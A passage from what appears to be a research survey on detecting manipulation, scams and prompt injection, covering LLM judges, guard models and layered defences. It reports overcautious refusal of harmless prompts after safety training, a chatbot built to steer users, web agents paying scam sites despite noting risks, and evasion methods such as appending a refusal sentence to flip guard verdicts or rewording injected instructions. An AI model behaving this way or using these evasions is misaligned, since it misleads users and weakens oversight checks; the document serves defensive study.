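| GPT-4.1 | One named type | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten types | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | No types named | 80% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | One named type | 82% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten types | 82% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | No types named | 73% | 10% |
| o3 | One named type | 78% | 10% |
| o3 | All ten types | 67% | 13% |
| o3 | No types named | 48% | 3% |

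Average recall was lowest for all three judges when the instructions named no type of manipulation, but the effect varied widely by type. GPT-4.1 caught 77% of deliberately vague answers when its instructions named vagueness, but only 4% when they gave no definition. Many people wouldn't call a vague answer manipulative unless told to, so that drop partly reflects disagreement about what counts as manipulation. Naming commercial manipulation lowered GPT-4.1's recall from 96.5% to 68%, but also lowered its false-positive rate from 32% to 13%.

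Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because an answer could contain a second type of manipulation that the label didn't cover. Even so, the judges weren't ready for use where manipulation is rare. If one answer in a hundred were manipulative, GPT-4.1's average detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 8% when the type of manipulation was named and 4% when it wasn't.

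These judges were looking for manipulation that the researchers had made obvious. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with a chatbot that tried to steer people over a longer conversation. The team was building an interface that warns users about a chatbot's manipulative tactics, and wanted a classifier to infer the tactics and hidden aims from the text. Two team members labelled 100 replies by hand. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, hardly better than chance.

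Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier and had the chatbot record, before each reply, which tactic it planned to use. In an experiment with 488 people, warnings based on those plans reduced the shift in users' beliefs towards the chatbot's aim by 78%. An outside detector doesn't have access to such plans, so the experiment shows what accurate warnings could achieve but doesn't measure how well current classifiers would perform.

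A pilot with 100 replies is too small to show how well language models recognise tactics in general. The classifier's score is also hard to interpret because the humans disagreed, which left no clear standard to judge it against. By contrast, the three annotators in *Unknown Unknowns* had an agreement of 0.93 on emotional manipulation, probably because it was so overt.

### Pattern filters, persuasion scores and text length

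Sellers have begun to aim persuasive text at language models as well as at people. Some search and shopping services use a language model to rank products or web pages by their descriptions, and a seller can add text to its own description arguing that it should rank first. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,152 such texts and 5,754 honest ones. Half of the attacks imitated step-by-step reasoning and half imitated customer reviews. The immediate target is software, so this is manipulation only in a broad sense, but the tactics are familiar from advertising and shoppers may read the text too.

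The researchers tried two hand-written pattern filters. The first, which used 20 patterns published with the attack method, caught 88.9% of the reasoning attacks but only 34.4% of the review attacks, and it flagged 19.6% of honest texts. Words like "first", "then" and "step" fit text that imitates reasoning, but they also occur in ordinary product descriptions. The second filter used the researchers' own patterns and required at least two matches. It caught 79.2% of the reasoning attacks and 70.5% of the review attacks, and flagged 14.2% of honest texts.

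The main detector, SCI-Defense, uses a language model to score each text from 0 to 1 on five devices: authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors, and reasoning that leads the reader to a fixed conclusion. In practice, it flags a text if any device scores about 0.8 or more. The score and two minor checks together caught 89.6% of reasoning attacks and 96.2% of review attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. The minor checks caught hardly any of these attacks.

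Recall fell from 97.5% on Amazon products to 50.0% on informational web passages for reasoning attacks, and from 100% to 77.1% for review attacks. The arguments for web passages were less forceful. The missed attacks, most of which were on web passages, scored 0.17 on average for attacking competitors, compared with 0.69 across all attacks.

The detector still usually ranked attacks above honest passages, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in all six web domains, so the main fault was a misplaced threshold. The researchers had chosen it on a mixture with five shopping queries for every web query, which means the web passages weren't an unseen domain. At that threshold, the detector flagged 0.4% of honest web passages and 1.4% of honest products. This suggests that a separate, lower threshold for web passages would have caught more attacks with few extra false alarms. Yu and colleagues don't break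 down the pattern filters' results by domain, so it isn't clear whether the filters' performance fell more or less than the persuasion score's.

Text length alone detected attacks with an AUROC of 0.988, about the same as the persuasion score. The typical attack was 4,444 characters long and the typical honest text 1,240. When the researchers shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, the AUROC for length fell to between 0.47 and 0.51, while the persuasion score still reached 0.82 to 0.96, depending on how much of the attack survived the cut. Shortening also weakened the attacks, and 17.5% to 19% reached the top three places, down from 51%. But of the 197 shortened attacks that succeeded, 172 stayed below the detector's threshold.

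The persuasion score is in effect a list of tactics. When the researchers removed the score for guided reasoning, recall fell to 59% on reasoning attacks and 40% on review attacks. In another test, they added short passages to product descriptions. The detector caught all 120 passages that invented authorities and all 120 that claimed false popularity, but only 1 of 120 that listed every conceivable use and user of the product. This method uses none of the five devices, yet it improved the product's rank in 17.5% of cases.

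The figures need some caution because one language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts. The results were similar when a stronger model from the same company did the judging. One of the researchers is also affiliated with TopCited.ai, which uses the system.

### The same device can count for or against

A persuasive device may not mean the same thing in every subject, even if a word list recognises it in all of them. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 55 features built from word lists and simple rules, grouped into 15 dimensions such as evidence, urgency and emotion. People who compared pairs of texts without seeing the scores agreed with the index 86% of the time about which text showed more of a given dimension.

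The researchers then used logistic regression to predict which arguments people find persuasive, not which are manipulative. Logical connections between sentences had the largest weight in one collection of online debates, but a weight indistinguishable from zero in three other datasets. Within that collection, talk of consequences was associated with more persuasive arguments in a debate about fathers (a weight of 0.75) and less persuasive ones in a debate about who founded a city (−0.60). A classifier trained on the first debate would wrongly treat talk of consequences as a sign of persuasiveness in the second.

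Gong and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset, so their scores don't measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose on a new dataset. Hamid and colleagues' list of fear words may be a real example of a feature whose weight had the wrong sign for new email.

### Which kind of novelty hurt which detector

| What changed | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, with the same stock sentences | Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned models | AUROC 0.886 to 0.884 |
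| Disclosed weakness, and usually the tactic | The same | AUROC 0.840 to 0.730 |
| Goal concealed instead of open | Fine-tuned models that attribute a push to the company | AUROC 0.937 to 0.533 on closed models |
| Topic known only from harmless answers | Srivastav and colleagues' embedding classifiers | F1 below 0.15 for several types |
| Web passages instead of products | Yu and colleagues' persuasion score | Recall 97.5% to 50.0% on reasoning attacks, AUROC still at least 0.96 |
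| Reviews instead of step-by-step reasoning | Published pattern filter | Recall 88.9% to 34.4% |
| Attacks cut to ordinary length | Length check | AUROC 0.99 to about 0.5 |

The fine-tuned models worked in a new domain when customers and assistants kept using familiar language, but did worse when the tactic or phrasing changed. The embedding classifiers failed on a new topic even though the tactic was the same, but their training examples on that topic were all harmless, which could have taught them to classify it as harmless. "Unseen domain" therefore covers at least two cases that need separate tests, one where the detector has no examples from the domain and one where it has only harmless examples.

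The pattern filter is the only fixed word list in the table, and it failed on a different style of argument. Separate results for products and web passages would show whether it also does worse in a new domain. Jiang and colleagues plan to release their data and code. Someone could then retrain the TF-IDF classifier with one domain left out, ideally with customers who describe their troubles differently in each domain.

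## Checking whether a trained safety classifier is still matching words

Many AI systems use a guard model, a classifier that screens users' prompts or the system's replies for harmful content. A guard model has no written word list, but training can leave it relying on certain words almost as heavily as a keyword detector does. The influence of those words is spread over the model's numerical weights, so a buyer can find them only by testing the model.

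### How a classifier learns a list nobody wrote

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples. If a word and a label nearly always occur together, relying on the word reduces those errors, even if the word has nothing to do with harm.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in two datasets that developers use to train guard models. The table counts replies to harmful prompts.

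| Reply | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A rule that called every refusal unharmful and every other reply harmful would correctly label 89% of these replies in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. This is probably because developers often get the unharmful replies from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without it. But the rule fails when a reply contains a refusal and is still harmful.

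Once a classifier can label its training examples by matching words, it has little pressure to learn what harm is, because each example changes the weights in proportion to the classifier's remaining error on it. Suppose the classifier starts by giving every text a 50% chance of being harmful, so its error on each is 0.5. If one word is enough to raise the probability of the correct label to 99%, the error falls to 0.01, and the example then pushes the classifier only one-fiftieth as strongly towards learning anything else.

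Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *DeShortcut-Align* for language models that learn to refuse harmful prompts. A cue that looks the same in every example gives a less noisy training signal than the meaning of a whole prompt, so the model learns the cue first and then has little error left to learn from. They call this a heuristic analysis of a simplified model, not a proof. It fits one of their training runs, in which the model's reward neared its maximum after about 40 steps, while its refusals of harmless prompts kept rising until about step 100.

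Learned words can cause false alarms if they occurred mostly in harmful training texts, or misses if they occurred mostly in harmless ones. Most keyword lists contain only alarming words, but a trained classifier also learns reassuring ones, like the corporate vocabulary that Bobe and colleagues found in their email classifier. A manipulation classifier could learn to treat "take your time" as a sign that a message is harmless if the phrase appeared only in harmless training messages.

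The following checks can expose this fault, though each result has other possible causes.

| Check | Result if the classifier relies on words | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Count words in the training data | Some words occur almost only with one label | The word really does indicate harm |
| Keep the words, change the meaning | Both versions get the same verdict | The harmless version is ambiguous |
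| Keep the harm, add a sentence | The verdict changes, but neutral sentences don't change it | The sentence makes the text less harmful |
| Reword harmful texts | Recall drops | The rewording weakened the harm |
| Use harmless texts with alarming words | False positives rise | The threshold is too low for all harmless texts |

### Counting the words that predict a label

The cheapest check needs only the training data. For each word, the tester counts the safe texts that contain it, *s*, and the unsafe texts that contain it, *u*, and calculates

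|*s* − *u*| / (*s* + *u*).

The score is 0 if the word is equally common in both and 1 if it occurs in only one. For the refusals that Feng and colleagues counted, the score is 1 in WildGuardMix and 0.99 in GR-Train. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses almost the same formula to decide which mistakes its classifier should learn most from.

A word that occurs in only one text always gets a raw score of 1, so the tester should ignore rare words. The score also depends on the balance of the labels. If 90% of the texts are safe, even "the" scores about 0.8, so only words that score well above that, or that lean towards the unsafe texts, deserve attention. It also helps to count phrases with the same function as a group, as Feng and colleagues did with refusals, because each phrasing may be too rare to stand out.

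A high score doesn't prove a fault, because the name of a nerve agent may predict harm for good reasons, and a classifier may ignore a word that would have been an easy shortcut. Buyers often can't count words in the training data because developers don't disclose it. Two of the six guard families in the refusal study, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, had undisclosed training data, so the researchers could only test how those models behaved.

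### Same words, different meaning

Matched pairs test behaviour directly. Liu and colleagues took 150 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each, using the same sensitive words for a purpose such as education or defending a computer system. They identified the sensitive words by hiding each word of the harmful prompt in turn and measuring how much the probability of a refusal changed. These pairs are less closely matched than pairs that differ in a single word, because the two prompts share only the sensitive words.

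They tested a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It decides for itself whether to refuse, so it has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, as a separate guard does. After standard safety training, it resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but wrongly refused 94.7% of their harmless twins. A model that looked only at the shared words would refuse both equally often, and these two rates were four percentage points apart. Testing only the harmful prompts would have given a nearly perfect result.

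The 94.7% may overstate outright refusals, because it includes every response short of a full answer, even an answer with an unnecessary warning. Still, safety training made the problem much worse. On 100 harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, the false-refusal rate rose from 0% before the training to 70% after it.

Liu and colleagues then trained another version with harmless prompts that contained sensitive words, and added a step to make its refusals depend less on the formatting around a prompt. It still resisted 98.0% of the harmful prompts, but wrongly refused only 32.7% of the twins. This comparison favours the new version because it was trained on twins made in the same way. On XSTest, it refused 29% of the harmless prompts, down from 70%. This is more independent evidence of improvement, though 29% is still high.

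### Same harm, one added sentence

Feng and colleagues reversed the design by keeping a harmful reply unchanged and adding a sentence of refusal. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that didn't refuse anything. The table gives results for 282 harmful replies, with the added sentence always in the same position. The F1 scores are for replies without an added sentence.

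| Guard model | Training data | F1 | Changed by a refusal | Changed by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 75.9 | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 78.4 | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 79.3 | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 66.8 | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 71.1 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.3 | 8.9% | 5.0% |
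| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 79.0 | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 74.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 73.4 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of the harmful replies, so adding a refusal could make it miss more than half of those. This weakness doesn't show in its ordinary F1. The first Nemotron guard has almost the same F1, but refusals affected it hardly more than the control sentences did. Without the controls, a tester might have blamed refusals for the Nemotron guard's 5.6%, although almost any added sentence would have had a similar effect.

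Aegis2 added 5,200 safe replies that went beyond refusing by explaining the harm, offering other help or changing the subject. These replies could plausibly explain the Nemotron guards' better results, but the guards also differ in size, underlying model and training method. A stricter experiment would train one model twice, with and without the varied replies. Size seems to matter, since the smaller guard in each family was generally more vulnerable, by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points across two test sets and three positions for the added sentence.

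The measure counts changed verdicts only among replies that the guard originally flagged, so a guard that never flags anything gets a perfect 0%. Feng and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they tried to repair WildGuard by switching off some of its artificial neurons. Refusals then changed no verdicts, but recall on unaltered replies had fallen from 67% to 30%.

A better repair switched off selected neurons and some attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. Across the seven repaired guards, this lowered the average share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% and left F1 almost the same. On a dataset not used in the repair, the share also fell, from 17.0% to 4.0%. The method requires access to a model's weights, so customers who use a guard through a web service can't apply it.

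### Rewording texts without changing their meaning

In a rewording test, people or a language model rewrite harmful texts, someone confirms that the new versions are still harmful, and the tester compares the classifier's recall on the original and reworded texts at the same threshold. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test by banning telltale phrases, and the performance of their fine-tuned detectors fell only slightly.

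A style detector in *prompt-shield*, an open-source toolkit for finding prompt injections, did far worse. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes this hand-built detector, which compares the writing style of neighbouring passages using nine features, such as the share of capital letters and of commanding verbs. It assumes that planted instructions have a different author from the surrounding document. In the first test, on 30 documents with planted instructions and 50 without, the toolkit reached an F1 of 1.000 with this detector switched on. On 50 new documents, 30 of which contained reworded instructions, the style detector caught none of them and its F1 was 0.000.

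The two scores aren't directly comparable. In the first test, the toolkit's keyword patterns were also running and caught 24 of the 30 attacks on their own, for an F1 of 0.889, so the style detector only had to help with the other six. Munirathinam had also built the first documents knowing what the detector measures, and acknowledges that the test was therefore not fully independent. The reworded instructions matched the conversational tone of the surrounding text, which removed the contrast the detector relied on. On the new documents, the style detector, the patterns and a third detector together caught 22 of the 30 attacks. Their combined F1 of 0.815 implies two false alarms on the 20 harmless documents.

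The style detector's failure illustrates how little a perfect score means when the test texts share the features the developer had in mind. It isn't direct evidence about trained guards, because the style detector isn't a neural network.

Munirathinam also ran the keyword patterns alone on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks that were not used to design them. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told a model to disregard its instructions, but only about 37% of planted instructions that looked like ordinary requests. If a trained classifier's results on the two groups are similar to these, it may well be relying on the same words.

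Some testers delete words instead of rewording the text. LEG, Islam and Surdeanu's classifier, highlights the words behind each verdict. On one test set, hiding the top word in each prompt lowered F1 from 87.8 to 66.1, and hiding the top three lowered it to 37.8. Islam and Surdeanu reasonably take this as evidence that the highlighted words influenced the verdicts. But this test can't show whether the classifier relies too much on words, because hiding "kill" in "How to kill someone?" also removes the evidence of harm. A rewording such as "How can I end a person's life?" keeps that evidence.

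### Harmless texts full of alarming words

XSTest contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Islam and Surdeanu trained the largest version of LEG separately on three datasets and ran each classifier on XSTest. The recall figures below are calculated from their F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| Training data | False-positive rate | Recall | F1 |
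|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 1.6% | 88.5% | 92.9 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 22.0% | 81.5% | 78.0 |
| ToxicChat | 11.2% | 71.5% | 77.1 |

On test prompts from their own datasets, the WildGuardMix and AEGIS2.0 versions had nearly identical F1 scores, 87.7 and 87.5, but alarming words misled the AEGIS2.0 version almost fourteen times as often. Both versions used the same classifier design, so the difference must come from the training data. WildGuardMix is also the dataset with no harmful refusals, so a classifier may learn to handle alarming words in prompts and still learn a shortcut for judging replies from the same data.

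F1 alone is a poor way to report this test. The AEGIS2.0 and ToxicChat versions have similar F1 scores, but the first raises more false alarms and the second misses more harmful prompts. For guards from other developers, Islam and Surdeanu could give only F1 scores from another paper, which range from 43.4 for Llama Guard 3 1B to 88.9 for the much larger Llama Guard 2. Flagging every prompt would score 61.5. If the other paper used the same 450 prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B must have missed more than a third of the harmful ones, however many harmless ones it flagged, so reacting to alarming words can't fully explain its low score. The outside guards all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

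Results on harmless prompts should also be reported with recall, since a guard can avoid false alarms by flagging very little. Munirathinam's results show the usual trade-off for word matching. When he added a detector that also accepts synonyms of known attack words, the toolkit caught 14 of 60 attacks in one collection instead of 1, but false alarms rose from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless queries that contain attack vocabulary.

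### What carries over from keyword lists

A keyword detector can only flag texts that contain a listed item, but a neural classifier doesn't have this limit. It usually starts from a language model that has already learned how words relate to one another, so it can respond to words that never appeared in its labelled examples.

Islam and Surdeanu tested this by removing four topics from LEG's training data. F1 stayed at 98.9 for disinformation, slipped from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud, and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence. Only copyright fell sharply, from 87.3 to 62.2. A list of topic words would be unlikely to do so well on the first three. Copyright may have dropped because its requests have less in common with the remaining topics, but the experiment didn't test this.

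However, the four topics came from the same dataset as the rest of the training data, and changing the dataset lowered performance more. The largest LEG trained on WildGuardMix had an F1 of 61.7 on ToxicChat, compared with 78.6 for the version trained on ToxicChat itself. Good results on a new topic therefore don't guarantee good results on text from a new source, much as Abbasi and colleagues found with their word-based detector.

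A classifier that generalises can also apply a mistaken association to new phrasings. The refusal study tested phrasings beyond its three main ones, and they also changed verdicts. More complete refusals had a stronger effect on WildGuard, while a fragment that shared words with a refusal but didn't refuse anything had none. WildGuard had evidently learned to associate refusing in general, not just a fixed phrase, with being harmless. Correcting this is harder than deleting a bad entry from a keyword list, because the association covers phrasings nobody has listed.

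### Misses raise no alarm

Shortcuts based on reassuring words are more dangerous than those based on alarming words because their errors are less likely to be reported. If an alarming word makes the classifier block a harmless question about stopping a computer program, the user notices and may complain. But when reassuring words make it pass a harmful reply, there is often nobody to report the error. The person who asked for the reply may have wanted it, and a customer manipulated by a chatbot may never realise it.

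An operator can't tell from a guard's log of flagged replies whether the guard is missing more harmful replies or there are fewer to catch. Suppose a guard screens 100,000 replies a day, 200 of them harmful, with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 140 harmful replies and 998 harmless ones. If the harmful replies start to use unfamiliar wording and recall falls to 10%, the guard flags 20 harmful replies and the same 998 harmless ones, so the total drops from 1,138 to 1,018. The operator would see almost the same result if recall were still 70% and only 29 replies a day were harmful.

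Reviewing replies that the guard has passed is slow, because a random 1,000 would contain only about two of the 180 misses. It is quicker to run 100 freshly worded replies, already labeled harmful, through the guard at regular intervals. The guard would catch about 70 of them at the old recall and about 10 at the new one.

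## Choosing what to use beside or instead of a list

A keyword list is cheap, fast and easy to inspect, so few services need to drop theirs. They also need another method for messages the list can't match, and the right one depends on what they expect to be new in those messages.

### Keeping the list as a first stage

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) reports that 75 hand-written patterns for detecting prompt injection had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 14.1%. Almost everything the patterns flagged was an attack, but they missed about six attacks in seven.

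The exact figures, 14.1% recall and 99.2% precision, are doubtful. Corll's test set had 248 attacks, so 14.1% recall means 35 hits. Precision would then be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one, so the 99.2% must come from other texts or another calculation. Almost half the test texts were attacks, so the two percentages, taken at face value, imply a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, precision would drop to about 41% if only 1 text in 200 were an attack. That is good enough if a person checks every match, but not for automatic blocking.

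A list is therefore most useful against repeats of wording that someone has already reported, and each check takes less than a millisecond.

### Finding new entries sooner

Registries usually rely on reports, but *LOKI* looks for scam websites through search engines. Its developers started with 1,663 known scam sites and used Google's advertising tool to collect about 1.5 million related search phrases. They removed phrases containing brand names, then used a model to score the rest by how many scam sites a search for each one was likely to return.

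One model learned from each phrase and descriptions of its search results. A second model then learned to imitate the first using only the phrase, so the system can score a phrase without running a search. The developers ran the 20 best phrases in each of 49 categories through four search engines and collected 271,161 sites. A separate classifier labelled 52,493 of them as scams.

Nobody confirmed most of those labels. ScamAdviser, a service that rates websites, gave about 38% of the sites a score that earlier researchers had treated as safe. Some of these may be scams that ScamAdviser missed, but others could be honest shops. The classifier was trained on well-reviewed Trustpilot businesses as its examples of honest sites, so it may wrongly flag small shops with few reviews. A registry maintainer should treat the 52,493 sites as leads to check before listing them.

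The scoring carried over to categories left out of training. Depending on the category, 12% to 30% of the results for the chosen phrases were scams, compared with 19% to 39% for the best possible choice. A version trained without the search-result descriptions reached 9% to 26%. In the shopping category, however, choosing phrases with moderate competition among advertisers worked as well as the model.

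The 52,493 sites came from categories that already had known scams. To search a new category, a maintainer needs a few websites from it. These can be harmless, so some letting agents' sites would be enough to start on housing. The method can find new web addresses and some new subjects, but only on sites that search engines index, so it can't find a private message like the uncle's.

### Labelling how the manipulation works

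When the subject is new but the tactic is familiar, labels that describe the tactic should help more than labels that describe the subject. *Beyond Risk Cues* describes two videos that both promise free iTunes gift cards for about 30 seconds of app use. One shows a fake "generator" that tells viewers to install an app to unlock gift-card codes. The other shows an app that gives users credits to spend in a reward catalogue. A topic label would put both under gift cards, so telling them apart requires a label for how the viewer supposedly gets the reward.

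The study's benchmark, MechScam, has 6,614 videos, each labelled with one of six scam mechanisms or one of six harmless categories. Six large language models not trained on the task flagged as scams 12% to 21% of the harmless videos that contained something suspicious. Two much smaller models, fine-tuned on the labels, flagged 7.6% and 5.9%. The researchers then trained versions in which one side argues that a video is a scam, the other argues that it isn't, and a judge decides after software checks the quotations. These versions flagged 4.4% and 5.2%. Recall fell from 87% to 85% for one model and rose from 86% to 90% for the other.

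These results show that labelled training helps with harmless look-alikes, but not that mechanism labels help in an unseen domain. The training and test videos cover the same mechanisms and come from the same two collections, and the study has no version trained on topic labels for comparison. The main support for mechanism labels is therefore the loose association between subject and tactic that Ma and colleagues found in their scam reports.

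Mechanism labels also take a lot of work. A language model drafted the annotations in MechScam, and people verified every draft. Some mechanisms were still hard to recognise, with a best F1 score of 0.50 for token investments and 0.63 for fake rewards. Four of the six mechanisms concern investments, and none fits the uncle's message. A maintainer would have to add one, such as an offer of relief in exchange for giving up a right immediately.

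### Training on close pairs

A classifier is less likely to rely on the subject or on alarming words if its harmful and harmless training texts share them. Corll arranged 5,000 texts into 32 groups, one for each combination of eight kinds of attack and four languages, but found no usable attacks for one combination. Within a group, the attacks and the harmless texts had similar formats, topics and lengths. Corll then used these texts to train a simple classifier that weights runs of three to five characters.

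On the same 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts, this simple classifier caught 96.0% of the attacks and raised 31 false alarms. Prompt Guard 2, a small neural classifier from Meta, caught 44.4% and raised 14 false alarms. It took a median of 49 milliseconds per text, compared with less than one for the simple classifier. The simple classifier had an advantage in this comparison because its training texts followed the same selection rules as the test texts.

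An earlier experiment, in which Corll mixed matched and unmatched training data, gives better evidence for the matching itself. The F1 score was 0.837 with only matched data and 0.788 with only unmatched data, a clear but modest gain from matching.

The simple classifier flagged 51.9% of 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quote or discuss attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. A stricter threshold reduced the simple classifier's rate to 12.3% but also lowered its recall. The groups controlled for language, format and length, but the classifier still couldn't distinguish quoted attacks from real ones.

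*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on closely matched pairs of prompts. Its developers divided harmful requests into more than 2,000 narrow subcategories. For each, they generated a harmful prompt and a harmless one with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. The word "accelerant", for example, can appear in a request for help with arson and in a question from a fire investigator. The full training set has about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages, and 65% of them are harmless.

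The smaller version's developers report average rates of 4.3% for false positives and 9.5% for missed harmful prompts across seven benchmarks. They compared it with guards of other sizes trained on other data, so these averages don't show how much the pairs contributed. The benchmarks may also not have been entirely new to the model, because the developers based the style of their prompts partly on the training portions of benchmark datasets. In the *DeShortcut-Align* experiment, harmless training prompts with sensitive words helped reduce false refusals, which supports the general idea.

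Close pairs suit services whose detectors keep flagging innocent texts that contain alarming words. But somebody has to think of each subject before writing a pair for it. If no pair covers bereaved tenants, the classifier may still handle the uncle's message correctly, but the pairs don't guarantee it.

### Checking what the sender claims

A scammer can reword an email endlessly, but often still has to pretend to be someone else. *PiMRef* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks for this pretence. It finds the words that identify the claimed sender, such as "Google Research", and looks up which email addresses that organisation really uses. It raises an alarm if the sender's address doesn't match and the email contains a request for action.

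The table compares PiMRef with SpamAssassin and a detector that prompts GPT-4. Nazario and PhishPot are collections of real phishing, and the tailored emails are invitations that a language model wrote for individual researchers.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall, Nazario | Recall, PhishPot | Recall, tailored emails | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 0.8% | 2.7% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 1.32 s |
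| GPT-4 with a prompt | 14.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 59.0% | 5.66 s |
| PiMRef | 1.2% | 91.2% | 86.0% | 99.0% | 0.04 s |

The tailored emails suit PiMRef unusually well, because the researchers made each one claim to come from a real organisation and gave it a random sender address. In a more informative field study of 10,183 real emails from five university accounts, PiMRef had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 87.9%.

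The method replaces a list of scams with a list of honest organisations, which presumably changes more slowly but still needs upkeep. Liu and colleagues had three interns check and correct the entries. The method can raise false alarms when an organisation sends mail through another company. The researchers exclude emails that claim no identity, such as "Hi, are you available?", and emails from hijacked accounts.

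The uncle would pass this check because he really is the uncle. The claim worth checking is the deadline his message implies, and somebody would have to phone the landlord to check it.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can in principle handle new wording, subjects and tactics because it doesn't need a list entry or training example for each new scam. *ReDence*, which also investigates sites, did well on scam categories left out of its training. But Jiang and colleagues found that untrained models were weak at telling exploitation from ordinary selling, so results depend heavily on the task.

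Whether a model catches a scam also depends on whether it is asked to look for one. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages and used them to test web agents, which browse sites to do jobs such as buying a product. When asked whether each site was a scam, agents built on six recent models correctly identified 97% of the scam sites. When given an ordinary task on the sites instead, the same agents stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of cases.

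Agents completed the payment or other final step in 22% of the tasks, ranging from 11% to 35% by model. In almost half of these failures, the agent had already noted a specific risk. One agent observed that a site charged 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, and then paid the fee. Agents completed the final step in 28% of the scams that required a payment, but in only 2% of those that required passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

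In tests with three of the models, adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request raised the share of scams that agents stopped and reported by 25 percentage points. It lowered the share of tasks they completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. An operator could also ask a separate model "Is this a scam?" before any payment, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

The 97% is probably optimistic for real sites. The researchers made sure a warning sign was visible before the final step, and for about half the scam sites they had to add it themselves. Many real scams show no warning sign until the buyer has paid. The models' false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 9%, but these are hard to judge from only 53 legitimate sites. At 9%, if 1 site in 200 were a scam, about 95% of the warnings would be wrong.

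Some scams look harmless until one reads many messages together. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* describes a system that keeps a running summary of a conversation. It first assesses the conversation after three messages, then every five messages if it finds no threat and every two if the threat looks high. It also checks the sender's phone numbers and addresses. It was 97.8% accurate on 278 conversations covering eight types of scam. The developers didn't report a test with one scam type held out.

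Language models cost more per text than the other options and can be slow. GPT-4, for example, took 5.66 seconds per email. Using them may also mean sending private conversations to an outside company, which is why this last system uses models that an organisation can run itself.

### Matching the option to what is new

| What is likely to be new | First choice | Evidence on new material | What it still misses |
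|---|---|---|---|
| The web address | A registry fed by active searching | Search phrases worked in held-out categories, but nobody confirmed most of the sites | Sites outside search engines, private messages |
| The wording of an impersonation | A check of the sender's claimed identity | Good results on real university mail | Hijacked accounts, senders who are who they say they are |
| Harmless texts with alarming words | Training on close pairs | Good benchmark averages, poor results on documents that discuss attacks | Subjects for which nobody wrote pairs |
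| The subject, with a familiar tactic | Tactic labels across many subjects | No direct test of mechanism labels | Tactics outside the labels |
| Both subject and tactic | A language model with general instructions, plus human review | Mixed, with many false alarms for some models | Subtle cases, and scams that show no sign before payment |
| The pace, with trust built over weeks | A system that follows the whole conversation | No held-out scam type | Conversations that move to another service |

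Most services face several of these at once. The uncle's message uses an old tactic on a new subject, so the fourth row applies. If nobody has labelled examples of false urgency outside investments, a language model is the fallback.

### Combining the layers

The simplest layered system has a list, then a classifier that considers context, then people who review the uncertain cases. If the classifier sees only messages that match the list, total recall can't exceed the list's own, which would be 14.1% for Corll's patterns. The classifier therefore has to read everything the list doesn't match. It also shouldn't treat the absence of a match as a sign of safety, a mistake that may explain why the lookup results hurt recall so badly in Topcuoglu and colleagues' tests.

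Suppose a service carries 100,000 messages a day, of which 500 are manipulative. It warns the recipient when a message matches the list or gets a high score from the classifier, and it sends messages with middling scores to reviewers. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Route | Manipulative | Harmless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the list | 50 | 50 | Warning |
| High classifier score | 200 | 100 | Warning |
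| Middling score | 150 | 900 | Human review |
| Low score | 100 | 98,450 | Delivered |

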